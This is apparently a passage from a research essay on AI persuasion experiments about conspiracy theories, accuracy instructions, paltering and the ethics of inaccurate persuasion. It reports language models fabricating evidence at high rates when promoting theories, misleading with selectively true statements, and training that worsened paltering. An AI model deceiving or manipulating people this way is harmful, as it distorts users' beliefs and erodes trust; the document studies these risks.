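In the main study, permission to make up evidence hardly changed the accuracy of a model's claims. Four experiments on conspiracy theories, which first appeared in January 2026 and were revised that July, tested the opposite instruction. A model told to use only accurate claims became much less persuasive when it argued for conspiracy theories, but lost little or no persuasiveness when it argued against them. It could still raise people's belief in a theory, and it did so mostly with true statements.

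### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, unlike most of the policy stances in the main study. A model can therefore argue for a false conclusion or a true one, and researchers can compare the two.

The 3,996 participants were adults in the United States, and each went through these steps:

1. They named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it.
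2. A model restated the theory in one sentence. They rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 continued.
3. Chance settled whether the chatbot would promote the theory or debunk it.
4. After the conversation, in which people sent four or five messages on average, they rated the same sentence again.

The four experiments differed mainly in the model and its instructions:

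| Study | Model | Instruction about evidence | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | May invent evidence | 1,092 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | May invent evidence | 814 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o | Accurate and truthful arguments only | 818 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Grok 4 | May invent evidence | 1,272 |

The study had no control group that held a neutral conversation, so its results are changes from before the conversation to after it. Comparing promotion with debunking is still fair because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other.

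The fact-checking also differed from the main study's. A different search-enabled model rated the claims, claims rated below 40 counted as false, and the percentages included only claims that supported the chatbot's assigned side. These differences make the percentages hard to compare with those for political issues. The method also raises the figures for promotion somewhat, because it counts specific statements of the theory itself as claims, and these are usually false.

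In the first two studies, the researchers could not detect a difference in how far promotion and debunking moved average belief, although debunking produced more very large changes in belief.

That may be partly because the conspiracy experiments included only people who were unsure to begin with. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models persuaded people 81 percent of the time when they argued for the truth and 78 percent when they argued against it, a gap that could easily be chance. In an exploratory analysis, the advantage of arguing for the truth was about one percentage point among people who had been 50 percent confident beforehand, and about 17 points among those who had been 90 percent confident. People who start out confident may more often know something that exposes a bad argument.

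### What the accuracy instruction did

The prompt in the second study allowed the model to invent evidence. The third study used the same model and procedure, but replaced that permission with an instruction that the model "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade.

| Standard GPT-4o | May invent evidence | Accurate arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting: rise in belief | 11.9 points | 4.55 points |
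| Debunking: fall in belief | 12.9 points | 10.98 points |
| Promoting: share of claims false | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Debunking: share of claims false | 4.5% | 4.0% |

When the model was free to invent evidence, it did so far more often when promoting than when debunking. Only 4.5 percent of its debunking claims were false, presumably because it had plenty of real evidence to use. The accuracy instruction could therefore remove far more false claims from promotion than from debunking. A campaign for a safe vaccine also has plenty of real evidence to use, so these results are more relevant to it than the results on policy stances.

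The instruction weakened promotion in two ways. In 14.8 percent of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as its prompt required. The researchers read 60 such conversations and found that the model had often started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. In these conversations, belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. In the remaining 85.2 percent, the model argued for the theory, but less effectively than before.

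These figures make it possible to work out how far belief rose when the model did as it was told:

4.55 = 0.852 × rise + 0.148 × (−14.4)

The rise is about 7.8 points. This is consistent with the researchers' estimate that the model kept 64 percent of its earlier effect in these conversations, since 64 percent of 11.9 points is 7.6.

Of the 7.35 points that promotion lost, about 4.1 therefore came from weaker arguments and 3.3 from the model's failure to argue for the theory, assuming that it nearly always argued for the theory in the second study. The researchers attribute the loss largely to the second cause, but by this calculation weaker arguments mattered at least as much. This matters for using the instruction as a safeguard, because a more obedient model might never switch sides, and the instruction would then remove only about a third of promotion's effect.

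### Whether accuracy costs anything

The debunking effect fell by 1.92 points, or about 15 percent, when the model had to be accurate. The researchers could not distinguish this drop from chance, but the result does not show that a model arguing for a true conclusion can be accurate without becoming less persuasive.

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real if the experiment was too small to detect it. The researchers report p-values above .21 for the differences in debunking between studies. A difference of 1.92 points with a p-value that high has a standard error of at least about 1.5 points, and so a margin of error of at least 3 points either way. The results therefore fit anything from a gain of about one point to a loss of nearly five. A loss of five points would be more than a third of the debunking effect.

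The second and third studies also recruited their participants separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to the accurate chatbot. The average age was 59 in the second study and 48 in the third. This gap may not matter much, because age did not reliably predict how much people changed their views, but the samples could also differ in ways that nobody measured. For example, one group might have named theories that are easier to refute.

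The comparison also changed two things at once, removing the permission to make things up and adding an instruction to be accurate. Most people who set up a persuasive chatbot would include neither in their prompt. The experiments don't show how much difference adding an accuracy instruction to an ordinary prompt would make, and for debunking it could make almost none.

Promotion fell nearly four times as much as debunking, too much for chance to be a plausible explanation. To find out whether the instruction to be accurate makes models slightly less persuasive when they argue for true conclusions, researchers would have to assign it at random within one sample. Given the spread of responses that the reported p-values imply, they would need at least about 2,000 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1.92-point loss. The third study had about 400 people in its debunking group.

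### Informing people instead of persuading them

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) randomly assigned GPT-4's instructions within one sample of 1,290 participants in the United States. Each participant believed a conspiracy theory of their own choosing, and the average rating was about 82 out of 100. GPT-4 then discussed the theory with them for three rounds. In the baseline condition, it was prompted to talk them out of the belief. Other conditions changed the prompt or what participants heard about the conversation beforehand.

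| Instruction to the model | Fall in belief (points) | Difference from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade (baseline) | 10.9 | |
| Give accurate information about the evidence | 11.6 | +0.55 (−3.73 to +4.88) |
| Persuade, in replies as short as possible | 13.8 | +2.69 (−1.49 to +6.90) |
| Persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.17 (−11.39 to −2.83) |

(The differences come from a statistical model that allows for people's earlier beliefs, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the raw averages.)

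The model instructed to inform people reduced their belief in the theory about as much as the one instructed to persuade them. Its prompt called for accurate information about the evidence, including why particular claims were true or false and what this implied about the theory as a whole, so it still described the theory as false if the evidence pointed that way. It did much less to build rapport, but this made no detectable difference.

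That is better evidence than the comparison between the second and third conspiracy studies, because the groups came from the same sample. But the interval still allows for a loss of 3.7 points, about a third of the baseline effect. Costello and colleagues note that these comparisons had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least six or seven points. The condition changed the model's goal as well as its accuracy, so it doesn't isolate how avoiding false claims affects persuasion.

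The instruction to be brief cut the model's output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and its claims from 26.2 to 17.7. The main study's estimate of 0.30 points per claim would predict a loss of about 2.6 points, but the interval here rules out a loss of more than about 1.5. The two studies counted claims differently and measured different kinds of belief, but the result suggests that a few well-chosen facts can produce most of the persuasive effect against a conspiracy theory. If so, an accurate debunker doesn't need a long list of obscure statistics, which is where the models in the main study seem to have made errors most often.

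Removing the facts had by far the largest effect. The model made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions, and relied instead on stories, analogies and emotional appeals. But the model was also told not to use reasoning, counterevidence or alternative explanations, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the missing facts alone.

A second experiment in the same paper used GPT-5.2 and added a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the persuasive conversation and by 1.4 points in the control group. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had an estimated 79 percent of the conversation's effect, so the effect depends mostly on what the model tells people rather than on the back-and-forth.

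Debunking gets harder when few facts are known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, each within two weeks of the event. The conversations lowered belief by about seven points compared with a chat on an unrelated topic. Compared with a fixed list of the known facts, they lowered it by 5.6 points for Trump and 6.5 for Kirk.

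Almost nothing was publicly known about the man who shot at Trump. The model relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories, and more often pointed out how much was still unknown and why that didn't prove there was a plot. Being honest about uncertainty can evidently persuade people too, so a model that has few facts doesn't have to invent them.

### Newer models that could invent evidence

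The fourth conspiracy study used four of the most advanced models available at the time, with their normal safeguards. All of them had permission to invent evidence. When their task was to promote a theory, they behaved very differently:

| Model | Argued for the theory as told | Share of claims false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
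| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |

GPT-5.2 reduced belief by 14 points because it mostly didn't argue for the theory as its prompt required. It argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 percent. One company's safeguards therefore produced much the same behaviour, without an instruction to be accurate, as that instruction had produced in some GPT-4o conversations. The drop is not evidence that accurate arguments for a theory reduce belief in it.

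Among the three models that usually complied, those that made a smaller share of false claims were more persuasive, with Claude first, Grok second and Gemini last. With only three models, this order would come up by chance one time in six. Part of the gap in persuasion also reflects how often each model complied. If the conversations in which a model didn't argue for the theory lowered belief by about 14 points, the rest raised it by roughly 24 points for Claude, 23 for Grok and 20 for Gemini.

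False claims still did not make the conversations less persuasive. Conversations in which more than 80% of the claims were false raised belief by 16 to 21 points. This fits the evidence from the political experiments.

The same three models also reduced belief when they debunked theories, by 17.1 points for Claude, 18.5 for Grok and 25.3 for Gemini. The study did not test them with an accuracy instruction. Such an instruction would probably weaken their promotion of conspiracy theories, as it did GPT-4o's, but the size of the effect could differ in models that fabricate so much more readily.

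### Corrections, trust and sharing

After the AI promoted a theory, the researchers had to correct any false beliefs it had caused. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. They then had a second conversation, in which another model with access to the whole transcript rebutted each false claim. Belief in the theory typically ended up lower than it had been at the start.

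People outside an experiment would seldom get such a correction. Participants received it within minutes, after an admission that they had probably been misled, and it went through the exact false claims they had heard, one by one. If nearly all of a chatbot's claims were true, there would be few false ones to rebut, and the correction would have to supply what the chatbot left out.

Participants showed no sign of distrusting the model that misled them. According to the paper's abstract and discussion, people found the AI more informative and more collaborative when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one, and their trust in AI rose more. One sentence in the results gives debunking the higher ratings, probably by mistake. The differences were small, at 0.23 standard deviations for the combined ratings and 0.09 for trust. Someone relying on their impression of the chatbot would have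 been unlikely to notice that it was misleading them.

Debunking did change what people were willing to share more than promotion did. In the fourth study, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share each one. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2 points. After promotion, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 points with Grok, and both increases could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. However, participants never had to publish the posts, so the experiment measured only their intentions.

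### True statements that mislead

The accuracy instruction cut false claims in conversations promoting the theories to 5.9 percent, yet belief in the theories still rose. The remaining false claims don't seem to explain the rise. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three studies. The figures for the second and third studies are close to their overall averages of 11.9 and 4.55 points.

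The researchers suggest that the model was paltering. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define paltering as the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression. One of their examples is a used car that twice failed to start in the past year and needed a mechanic each time. A buyer might ask whether it has ever had problems:

- A seller who says that it never has is lying.
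- A seller who says that it started without trouble last week, at five degrees below zero Fahrenheit, is paltering. The statement is true, but the buyer will take it as a no.
- If the buyer never asks and simply assumes that the car is sound, a seller who keeps quiet is misleading by omission.

Paltering usually leaves something out too, but it differs from silence because the speaker gives the listener a reason to believe something false. The distinction is easy to learn. After reading the definitions, 100 people recruited online correctly sorted an average of 7.9 out of nine examples into the three types.

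Intent separates paltering from carelessness. Someone who unknowingly gives a wrong figure is mistaken, not lying, and people can also mislead by accident with true statements. Powell, Bian and Markman (2020) call this inadvertent paltering in *When intents to educate can misinform*.

| | Speaker means to mislead | Speaker doesn't mean to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | Lie | Mistake |
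| The statement is true | Paltering | Inadvertent paltering |

Their example of inadvertent paltering comes from the American Diabetes Association's website, which said that most overweight people never develop type 2 diabetes. That is true, but Powell and colleagues give a figure of roughly 30 percent for the share of overweight people who have it. A reader could easily conclude that weight hardly matters. People did worse on a test of basic knowledge about diabetes after reading explanations like this one. The researchers then revised the text, mostly by reordering it and cutting distractions, and people learned from the new version.

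Powell and colleagues explain such effects with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Listeners assume that a speaker will tell the truth, stay relevant, give as much information as they need and be clear. They use these assumptions to infer what the speaker leaves out. If a friend names three restaurants as the good ones in town, people infer that the others are worse. A palterer tells the truth but breaks one of the other expectations, so the listener infers something false.

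The intent to mislead can come from whoever wrote a chatbot's prompt, whether or not a language model can intend anything itself. A prompt that tells a model to argue for one side using only true claims is close to a request for paltering if that side is wrong. A health charity that sincerely believes its conclusion could give a model the same prompt and accidentally mislead people if the conclusion turned out to be false.

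Training can also make paltering worse without any such prompt. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined four ways models' answers mislead: empty rhetoric, vague wording, paltering and unverified claims. It estimated how much worse off each one left the user, before and after training on human feedback. Paltering and unverified claims were about equally harmful before training. Afterwards, the harm from paltering had nearly doubled, which a developer who counted only false statements would have missed. Paltering was then the most damaging of the four.

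Paltering may not explain all of the increase in conspiracy belief that GPT-4o produced with accurate claims. Participants chose their own theories, and these included the idea that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which is more plausible than a faked moon landing. If a theory has real evidence behind it, someone who hears that evidence for the first time may be right to believe the theory a little more. The experiments can't separate people who were misled by true claims from people who were informed by them, because the researchers did not work out what each person should have believed after seeing all the evidence.

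### Ten studies, three of them positive

A simple invented case makes it possible to work that out exactly. Suppose ten studies have tested whether a food additive causes headaches. A study is positive if it finds a link. Each study has a 70 percent chance of being positive if the additive causes headaches, and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't. Before hearing about any of the studies, a person thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, which means odds of 1 to 1.

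Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, says that each positive study multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, and each negative one by 0.3/0.7:

odds after = odds before × (7/3)^positive × (3/7)^negative

Three of the ten studies were positive and seven were negative. A chatbot that argues for the link describes only the three positive ones, and describes them correctly:

odds = (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7, or a 93 percent probability that the additive causes headaches

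Someone who hears about all ten studies gets a different answer:

odds = (7/3)³ × (3/7)⁷ = (3/7)⁴ ≈ 0.034, or a 3 percent probability

Every claim the chatbot made was true, so a fact-checker would give it a perfect score. But the chatbot left the person 90 percentage points away from what the evidence supports. The person's only mistake was treating the three studies as the only ones or as a fair sample.

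Knowing how the chatbot chose the studies would partly protect them. Suppose they knew that ten studies existed, and that the chatbot would describe three positive ones if it could find them. When it described three, they would learn only that at least three of the ten were positive. The chance of that is 99.8 percent if the additive causes headaches and 62 percent if it doesn't, so their belief that it does should rise only from 50 percent to 62 percent. People who talk with a persuasive chatbot usually don't know how much evidence exists or how the model selected from it.

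True statements can also mislead a whole group of people. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) simulated policymakers who learn from scientists' results while a propagandist, modelled on the tobacco industry, passes on only the results that suit it. The policymakers could settle on the false conclusion even though every result they received was real. In some respects selective sharing worked better than paying for biased research, particularly when there were many scientists and the question was hard. More studies produce more results that favour the wrong side by chance, which gives the propagandist more to share. A language model trained on much of the scientific literature can draw on a similar supply of results.

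A false statement can also mislead someone less than a true one. If a careless chatbot told the person about all ten studies but wrongly said that only two were positive, they would conclude that the probability of a link was 0.6 percent. Their conclusion would be 2.6 percentage points from the right answer, compared with 90 points for the chatbot with the perfect score.

Instructing a model to be accurate can reduce lies and mistakes, as it did in the conspiracy experiments. It can't guarantee that the evidence the model presents is typical, that the model mentions the best objections, or that a person ends the conversation closer to the truth. Checking for those things requires comparing what the person believes afterwards with what all the evidence would support. That was easy with ten imaginary studies, but for questions such as whether a vaccine has a rare side effect, experts may need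 months to assemble the evidence and may still disagree about what it shows.

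## Whether a true conclusion justifies inaccurate persuasion

Suppose a health service wants more people over 65 to have a vaccine that really is safe. It can use a chatbot that makes only accurate claims, or a more persuasive one that gets more facts wrong. The argument for the second chatbot has four premises:

1. The conclusion is true, and whoever deploys the chatbot has good grounds for it.
2. The persuasive chatbot brings more people to that conclusion than an accurate, informative one would.
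3. The good of that outweighs the harm of the false claims people pick up on the way.
4. Persuading people like this does not wrong them.

The aim is common. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, mentions platforms or public bodies using persuasive AI to draw people away from harmful conspiracy theories or help them quit smoking. Neither use requires false claims, so anyone defending the argument has to show what false claims add. The second premise is the weakest on present evidence, and the fourth is hard to defend unless weakened.

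### Whether the conclusion is true

Some conclusions are about as secure as any that people act on, and even doctors have to give advice without certainty. For example, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a search-enabled model rate the conspiracy theories that participants named in the experiments on the accuracy instruction. The model rated 91 percent of them false and 2 percent true, so a chatbot that argued against all of them would have been right far more often than wrong.

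However, 2 percent of 3,996 participants is about 80 people. If the ratings were right, a chatbot that debunked whatever people named would have tried to talk those 80 out of a true belief. Some real conspiracies also went unexposed for decades. In a study that ran from 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis while letting them think they were being treated. A patient who suspected this in 1960 might have sounded like a conspiracy theorist, and the officials who had the authority to settle the matter worked for the agency that ran the study.

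Somebody therefore has to certify that the conclusion is true, and expertise alone may not qualify them to do so. Croce argues in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority* that the right to interfere with other people's inquiries depends on the virtues of whoever interferes, whether a person, a group or an institution. On a view like this, a regulator that publishes its evidence and corrects its mistakes would have a better claim to this right than a manufacturer with equally good scientists.

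The first premise also excludes most political campaigning, which argues for policy stances that are neither true nor false. Even the vaccine case involves a value judgement. Evidence can establish that serious side effects occur in one person in 100,000, but whether a healthy 30-year-old should accept that risk depends partly on what they care about.

### Whether inaccuracy wins more people over

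The best case for the second premise is that sound evidence can be dull. A story about one child who fell ill after a vaccination is easier to picture and remember than a trial of 30,000 people. A chatbot that invented an equally memorable story in favor of vaccination might persuade people whom the trial would not.

The conspiracy experiments do not show such an advantage. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its debunking effect by 1.92 points. This difference could be due to chance, but the true loss could also be as large as nearly five points. Even a real loss would be weak support for the premise, because so few false claims were involved. The chatbot made about 12 substantive claims per conversation in these studies. At that rate, it made about 0.57 false claims per debunking conversation when it was free to invent evidence and 0.48 when it had to be accurate, a difference of one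 false claim in every 11 or 12 conversations. If losing those claims had caused the whole 1.92-point drop, each would have been worth about 22 points, which is implausible. Any real loss must have come mainly from something else, such as more cautious wording.

When debunking, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards made false claims at a higher rate than the standard version (11.8 percent compared with 4.5 percent). It lowered belief by 12.1 points, and the standard version lowered it by 12.9. Participants for the two versions were recruited separately, so small differences mean little, but the extra false claims did not visibly increase persuasion.

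A defender could reply that a model debunking a well-known conspiracy theory has plenty of real evidence and little need to invent any, whereas a new vaccine might have only one trial behind it. But with only one trial, the health service also has weaker grounds for its conclusion. The first two premises are in tension, because stronger evidence for a conclusion gives an accurate chatbot more true things to say in support of it. Both premises hold most easily where the evidence is strong but hard to explain. Even there, the health service would first have to find out whether a clearer explanation worked as well as a false claim.

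### Three advisers with the same conclusion

An invented case shows how differently false claims can work. Half of the 30,000 people in a trial received a vaccine. Of the unvaccinated half, 60 went to hospital with the disease, compared with 12 of the vaccinated half. Serious side effects occur in about one person in 100,000. Ruth, who is 68, is undecided about whether the vaccine is safe and worth having, and talks to one of three advisers:

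- The first makes only true claims. She explains the trial, the rare side effect and the symptoms to watch for.
- The second gives the same explanation but adds that 40 million people in Japan have had the vaccine. The real figure is 4 million.
- The third barely mentions the trial. He rests his case on a study of two million people that found no serious side effects at all. No such study exists.

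Ruth starts at even odds. Suppose the full explanation and the invented study each multiply her odds by 9, while the Japanese figure and the passing mention of the trial each multiply them by 1.2. If she later learns that a claim was false, she removes its effect but keeps the rest.

| Adviser | Ruth's confidence after the conversation | After she learns which claim was false |
|---|---|---|
| Only true claims | 90% | 90% |
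| Incidental false statistic | 92% | 90% |
| Case rests on a false claim | 92% | 55% |

The incidental falsehood does less damage, but its benefit is still too small to justify the risk. It raised Ruth's confidence by less than two percentage points. If discovering it makes her distrust everything the second adviser told her, her confidence returns to 50 percent, even though the rest of the adviser's case was good.

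#### True belief on false grounds

Before Ruth discovers anything, she believes something true whichever adviser she has met. Philosophers have long asked whether believing something true is enough to know it. Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) describes Smith, who has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and knows that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but most philosophers agree that he doesn't know it, because it is true by luck.

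Ruth is in a similar position with the third adviser. She trusts an apparently competent source and reaches a true conclusion through a study that doesn't exist. A defender can reply that Smith was lucky, whereas the adviser chose his conclusion because the real evidence supports it. He would have told her if the vaccine had been dangerous, so her belief does depend on the facts, through his knowledge of them.

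That reply is good only as long as nothing changes. Ruth believes the vaccine is safe because of the study, not because the adviser vouches for it, and she will reason from the study when something new comes up. A neighbour might fall ill after the vaccine, for example. If Ruth spoke to the first adviser, she can recall that serious reactions happen to about one person in 100,000. If she spoke to the third, she heard that they never happen, so the neighbour's illness seems to refute everything she was told.

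Plato raised the same issue with the example of a traveller who needs to get to Larissa. A guide who merely has a true opinion about the road might seem to do just as well as one who knows the way, and Axtell, in *Epistemic Value, Duty, and Virtue*, uses the example to introduce the question of what knowledge adds. Veritists hold that true belief is all that ultimately matters in inquiry. A familiar comparison is that two identical cups of coffee are equally good even if only one came from a reliable machine. By that standard, all three versions of Ruth are equally well off on the main question, and the second and third are worse off only because each also believes something false.

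Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, notes that even if veritism is right about inquiry, knowledge might still be worth more than true belief alone for other reasons, such as its practical use. Vaccination campaigns have a practical reason to prefer knowledge, because people need to hold on to their conclusion through rumours, side effects and the next booster, and a belief based on real evidence is better suited to that.

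### What the false claims cost

The third premise is strongest when lives are at stake. If a false statistic persuades someone to get a vaccine that saves their life, it would be odd to insist that the false belief harmed them more than the vaccine helped them.

Everyone who talks with an inaccurate chatbot hears its false claims, but only the extra people it persuades benefit from them. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations an accurate chatbot persuades 100 people to get vaccinated, while an inaccurate one that makes two false claims per conversation persuades 120. The inaccurate chatbot then makes 2,000 false claims for 20 extra vaccinations, or 100 false claims per extra vaccination.

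The trial figures show what those vaccinations would achieve. The vaccine cut the risk of going to hospital from 0.4 percent to 0.08 percent, so 20 extra vaccinations prevent 0.064 admissions on average:

extra admissions prevented = 20 × (0.004 − 0.0008) = 0.064

Preventing one more hospital admission would take about 15,600 conversations and 31,000 false claims. If the disease put 5 percent of unvaccinated people in hospital and the vaccine worked equally well, it would take 1,250 conversations and 2,500 false claims. With the same chatbot, the third premise might therefore hold in a severe epidemic but not in an ordinary winter.

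#### Side beliefs

The content of the false claims matters as much as their number. An inflated figure for Japan probably does little damage, but the claim that the vaccine has "no serious side effects" could do a lot. If Ruth has chest pain two days after the injection, she might stay at home because she has heard that the vaccine can't be responsible.

Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, calls effects like this epistemic spillovers. Evidence interacts with everything else a person believes, so interfering with it to correct one belief can distort another. Joshi concludes that anyone who interferes must be exceptionally well placed to know what will follow, which is rarely achievable in practice. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot could ask Ruth about her health and existing beliefs, but conversations as short as the main study's would hardly reveal everything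 relevant.

Spillovers can also be good. In an exploratory analysis, Costello and colleagues found that arguing against one conspiracy theory also lowered belief in theories the conversation had not covered, while arguing for one raised belief in the others. A persuasive chatbot's effects can evidently spread beyond the topic discussed, which makes it more important that the chatbot is right.

#### Later discovery and trust

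Inaccurate persuasion may reduce belief in a conclusion if people find out that they were misled. In the first conspiracy study, participants who had heard GPT-4o argue for a theory lost 19.2 points of belief when a second conversation exposed the false claims made in the first, and ended 5.8 points below where they had started. If exposure had the same effect on belief in a true conclusion, people would end up less convinced than if the chatbot had never talked to them.

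The fourth study is more favourable to the defender's case. When Costello and colleagues corrected false claims after conversations that had argued against a theory, the fall in belief persisted. People can apparently keep believing a true conclusion after learning that some of the evidence they were given for it was false, as Ruth did with the second adviser. But outside an experiment, people might get the correction months later from an opponent of vaccination, who would present the invented study as proof that the health service had something to hide.

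The health service may need people's trust again for a different vaccine or an outbreak. In the first conspiracy study, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the chatbot argued for a theory and by 0.37 when it argued against one. People therefore trusted AI more before they learned that the chatbot had misled them, so they may have had more trust to lose.

Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, describes a campaign in which US officials told the public that marijuana created "crazed killers" and that crack cocaine was instantly addictive. Bullock notes some reason to think such disinformation did more harm than good. Someone who tries marijuana and finds the warning absurd may also stop believing accurate warnings about heroin.

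### Whether it wrongs people

The usual defence of the fourth premise appeals to epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve what they believe or understand. According to *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman coined the term for cases in which someone who controls communication substitutes their own judgement for the audience's. His main example is judges keeping some kinds of evidence from jurors because it would probably mislead them. In a passage that Pritchard quotes, Goldman compares this to parents keeping dangerous toys from children.

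In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) gives a more general reason for it. People are prone to bias but overestimate their own reasoning, so they recognize other people's need for help more readily than their own. If they will never ask for help, someone may be justified in giving it anyway. On this view, a persuasive chatbot could overcome people's stubbornness and lead them to a belief they would be glad to have.

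#### Withholding evidence and inventing it

The courtroom example doesn't justify inventing evidence. A judge who excludes a rumour leaves the jurors with less information but doesn't tell them anything false. The rules of evidence are also public, and both sides' lawyers can challenge how a judge applies them. *Free Speech and Justified True Belief*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that prosecutors may not trick a jury into convicting even a guilty defendant. The legal system Goldman used for his best example therefore forbids the equivalent of what the third adviser does.

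Teaching is a closer precedent. Bullock discusses "lies-to-children", in which a teacher presents a false or incomplete theory as a step towards a better one. For example, students might learn that Newton's mechanics fully explains motion before they study quantum mechanics. But the students have signed up for lessons, and the next course corrects the simplification, whereas Ruth may talk to the chatbot only once.

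Even defenders of epistemic paternalism attach conditions to it. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that nothing about it is inherently objectionable, then discusses when it is justified in the chapter *Justifying Epistemic Paternalism*. Bernal and Axtell (2020) discuss his two conditions in *Epistemic Paternalism*, an essay collection that shares its title with his book. Under the alignment condition, the reasons for improving people's beliefs must not conflict with the other reasons that bear on the decision. Under the burden-of-proof condition, whoever interferes must have good evidence that it will leave people better informed. An inaccurate vaccine chatbot would be hard to justify under the second condition, since nobody has shown that its false claims leave people better informed overall than an accurate chatbot would.

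Bullock's main objection concerns why better beliefs matter. If they matter because they improve people's lives, then a false belief that improved someone's life would be just as good a reason to interfere, and the campaign against drugs would have been fine if it had worked. If they matter only for their own sake, it is hard to see why that would justify interfering with a competent adult.

The first half of this dilemma applies to the health service, which cares mainly about keeping people out of hospital. If good health outcomes justify the third adviser's invented study, they would equally justify a false conclusion that made people healthier. The truth of the conclusion is therefore a much weaker excuse for the method than the argument implies.

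#### Defending the lie in public

In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok argues that people who deceive for good ends tend to judge the lie from their own point of view, overrating its benefits and overlooking its damage to trust and to the people deceived. She says they should first look for a truthful alternative, then ask whether they could justify the lie to reasonable people, including those it would deceive.

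The courts' rules of evidence pass that second test, since jurors can know that judges filter evidence and still do their job. The inaccurate chatbot has more trouble passing it, because a notice reading "Some of what this adviser tells you about the vaccine will be false, because that gets more people vaccinated" would defeat its own purpose.

A milder notice might still help. One warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) told people which side the AI was instructed to argue. People who continue after reading such a warning have agreed to hear a one-sided case but not invented studies, so their agreement removes only part of the objection to persuading them. Warnings that protect people against persuasion would also reduce the advantage that the second premise depends on.

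Real consent is sometimes possible. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) mentions people who willingly submit to persuasion from coaching or weight-loss services. A smoker could ask a chatbot to use anything that works, including exaggeration. This may be the best case for the fourth premise, but persuading a smoker who has consented is no longer paternalism, and most people in a public vaccination campaign will not have asked for this.

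#### Persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues divide persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Their definition of manipulative AI output has three parts:

- The output is likely to change, shape or reinforce what someone believes, prefers or does.
- It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
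- It does so in a way that is likely to undermine the person's independence of mind or the quality of their decision.

The first adviser persuades Ruth rationally. The third manipulates her, because he misrepresents the evidence on the point that decides the matter for her. The second is harder to classify, because he misrepresents a figure, but Ruth would have made the same decision without it, so her decision may be no worse. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice and that many conversations contain both.

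Rational persuasion can still cause harm. In one example, someone is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. An adviser could do similar damage by leaving something out. Accuracy standards can also become paternalistic, as *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) discusses. A user who wants a quick answer may find added context pedantic, but the chatbot can shorten its answer without making it false.

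El-Sayed and colleagues, citing the philosopher Robert Noggle, describe manipulation as a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but other moral considerations can sometimes outweigh it. On this view, the fourth premise is false for the third adviser, who wrongs Ruth even if the vaccine saves her life. A defender can replace it with the weaker premise that persuading people like this wrongs them, but the benefit is large enough to justify the wrong. The benefit in the third premise then has to outweigh both the harm of the false claims and the wrong of manipulation, so it must be larger than before.

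Part of the concern is about power, regardless of who has it. The Blog of the APA's *On epistemic domination* (2025) defines epistemic domination as the capacity to control the evidence available to others, whether or not anyone uses it. Parents and teachers have this capacity and mostly use it well. A single vaccine chatbot has little of it, because Ruth can ask her doctor or search the web. A company whose chatbot answered most people's medical questions would have far more, and its good intentions could change if its owners did.

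### Falsehoods that nobody intended

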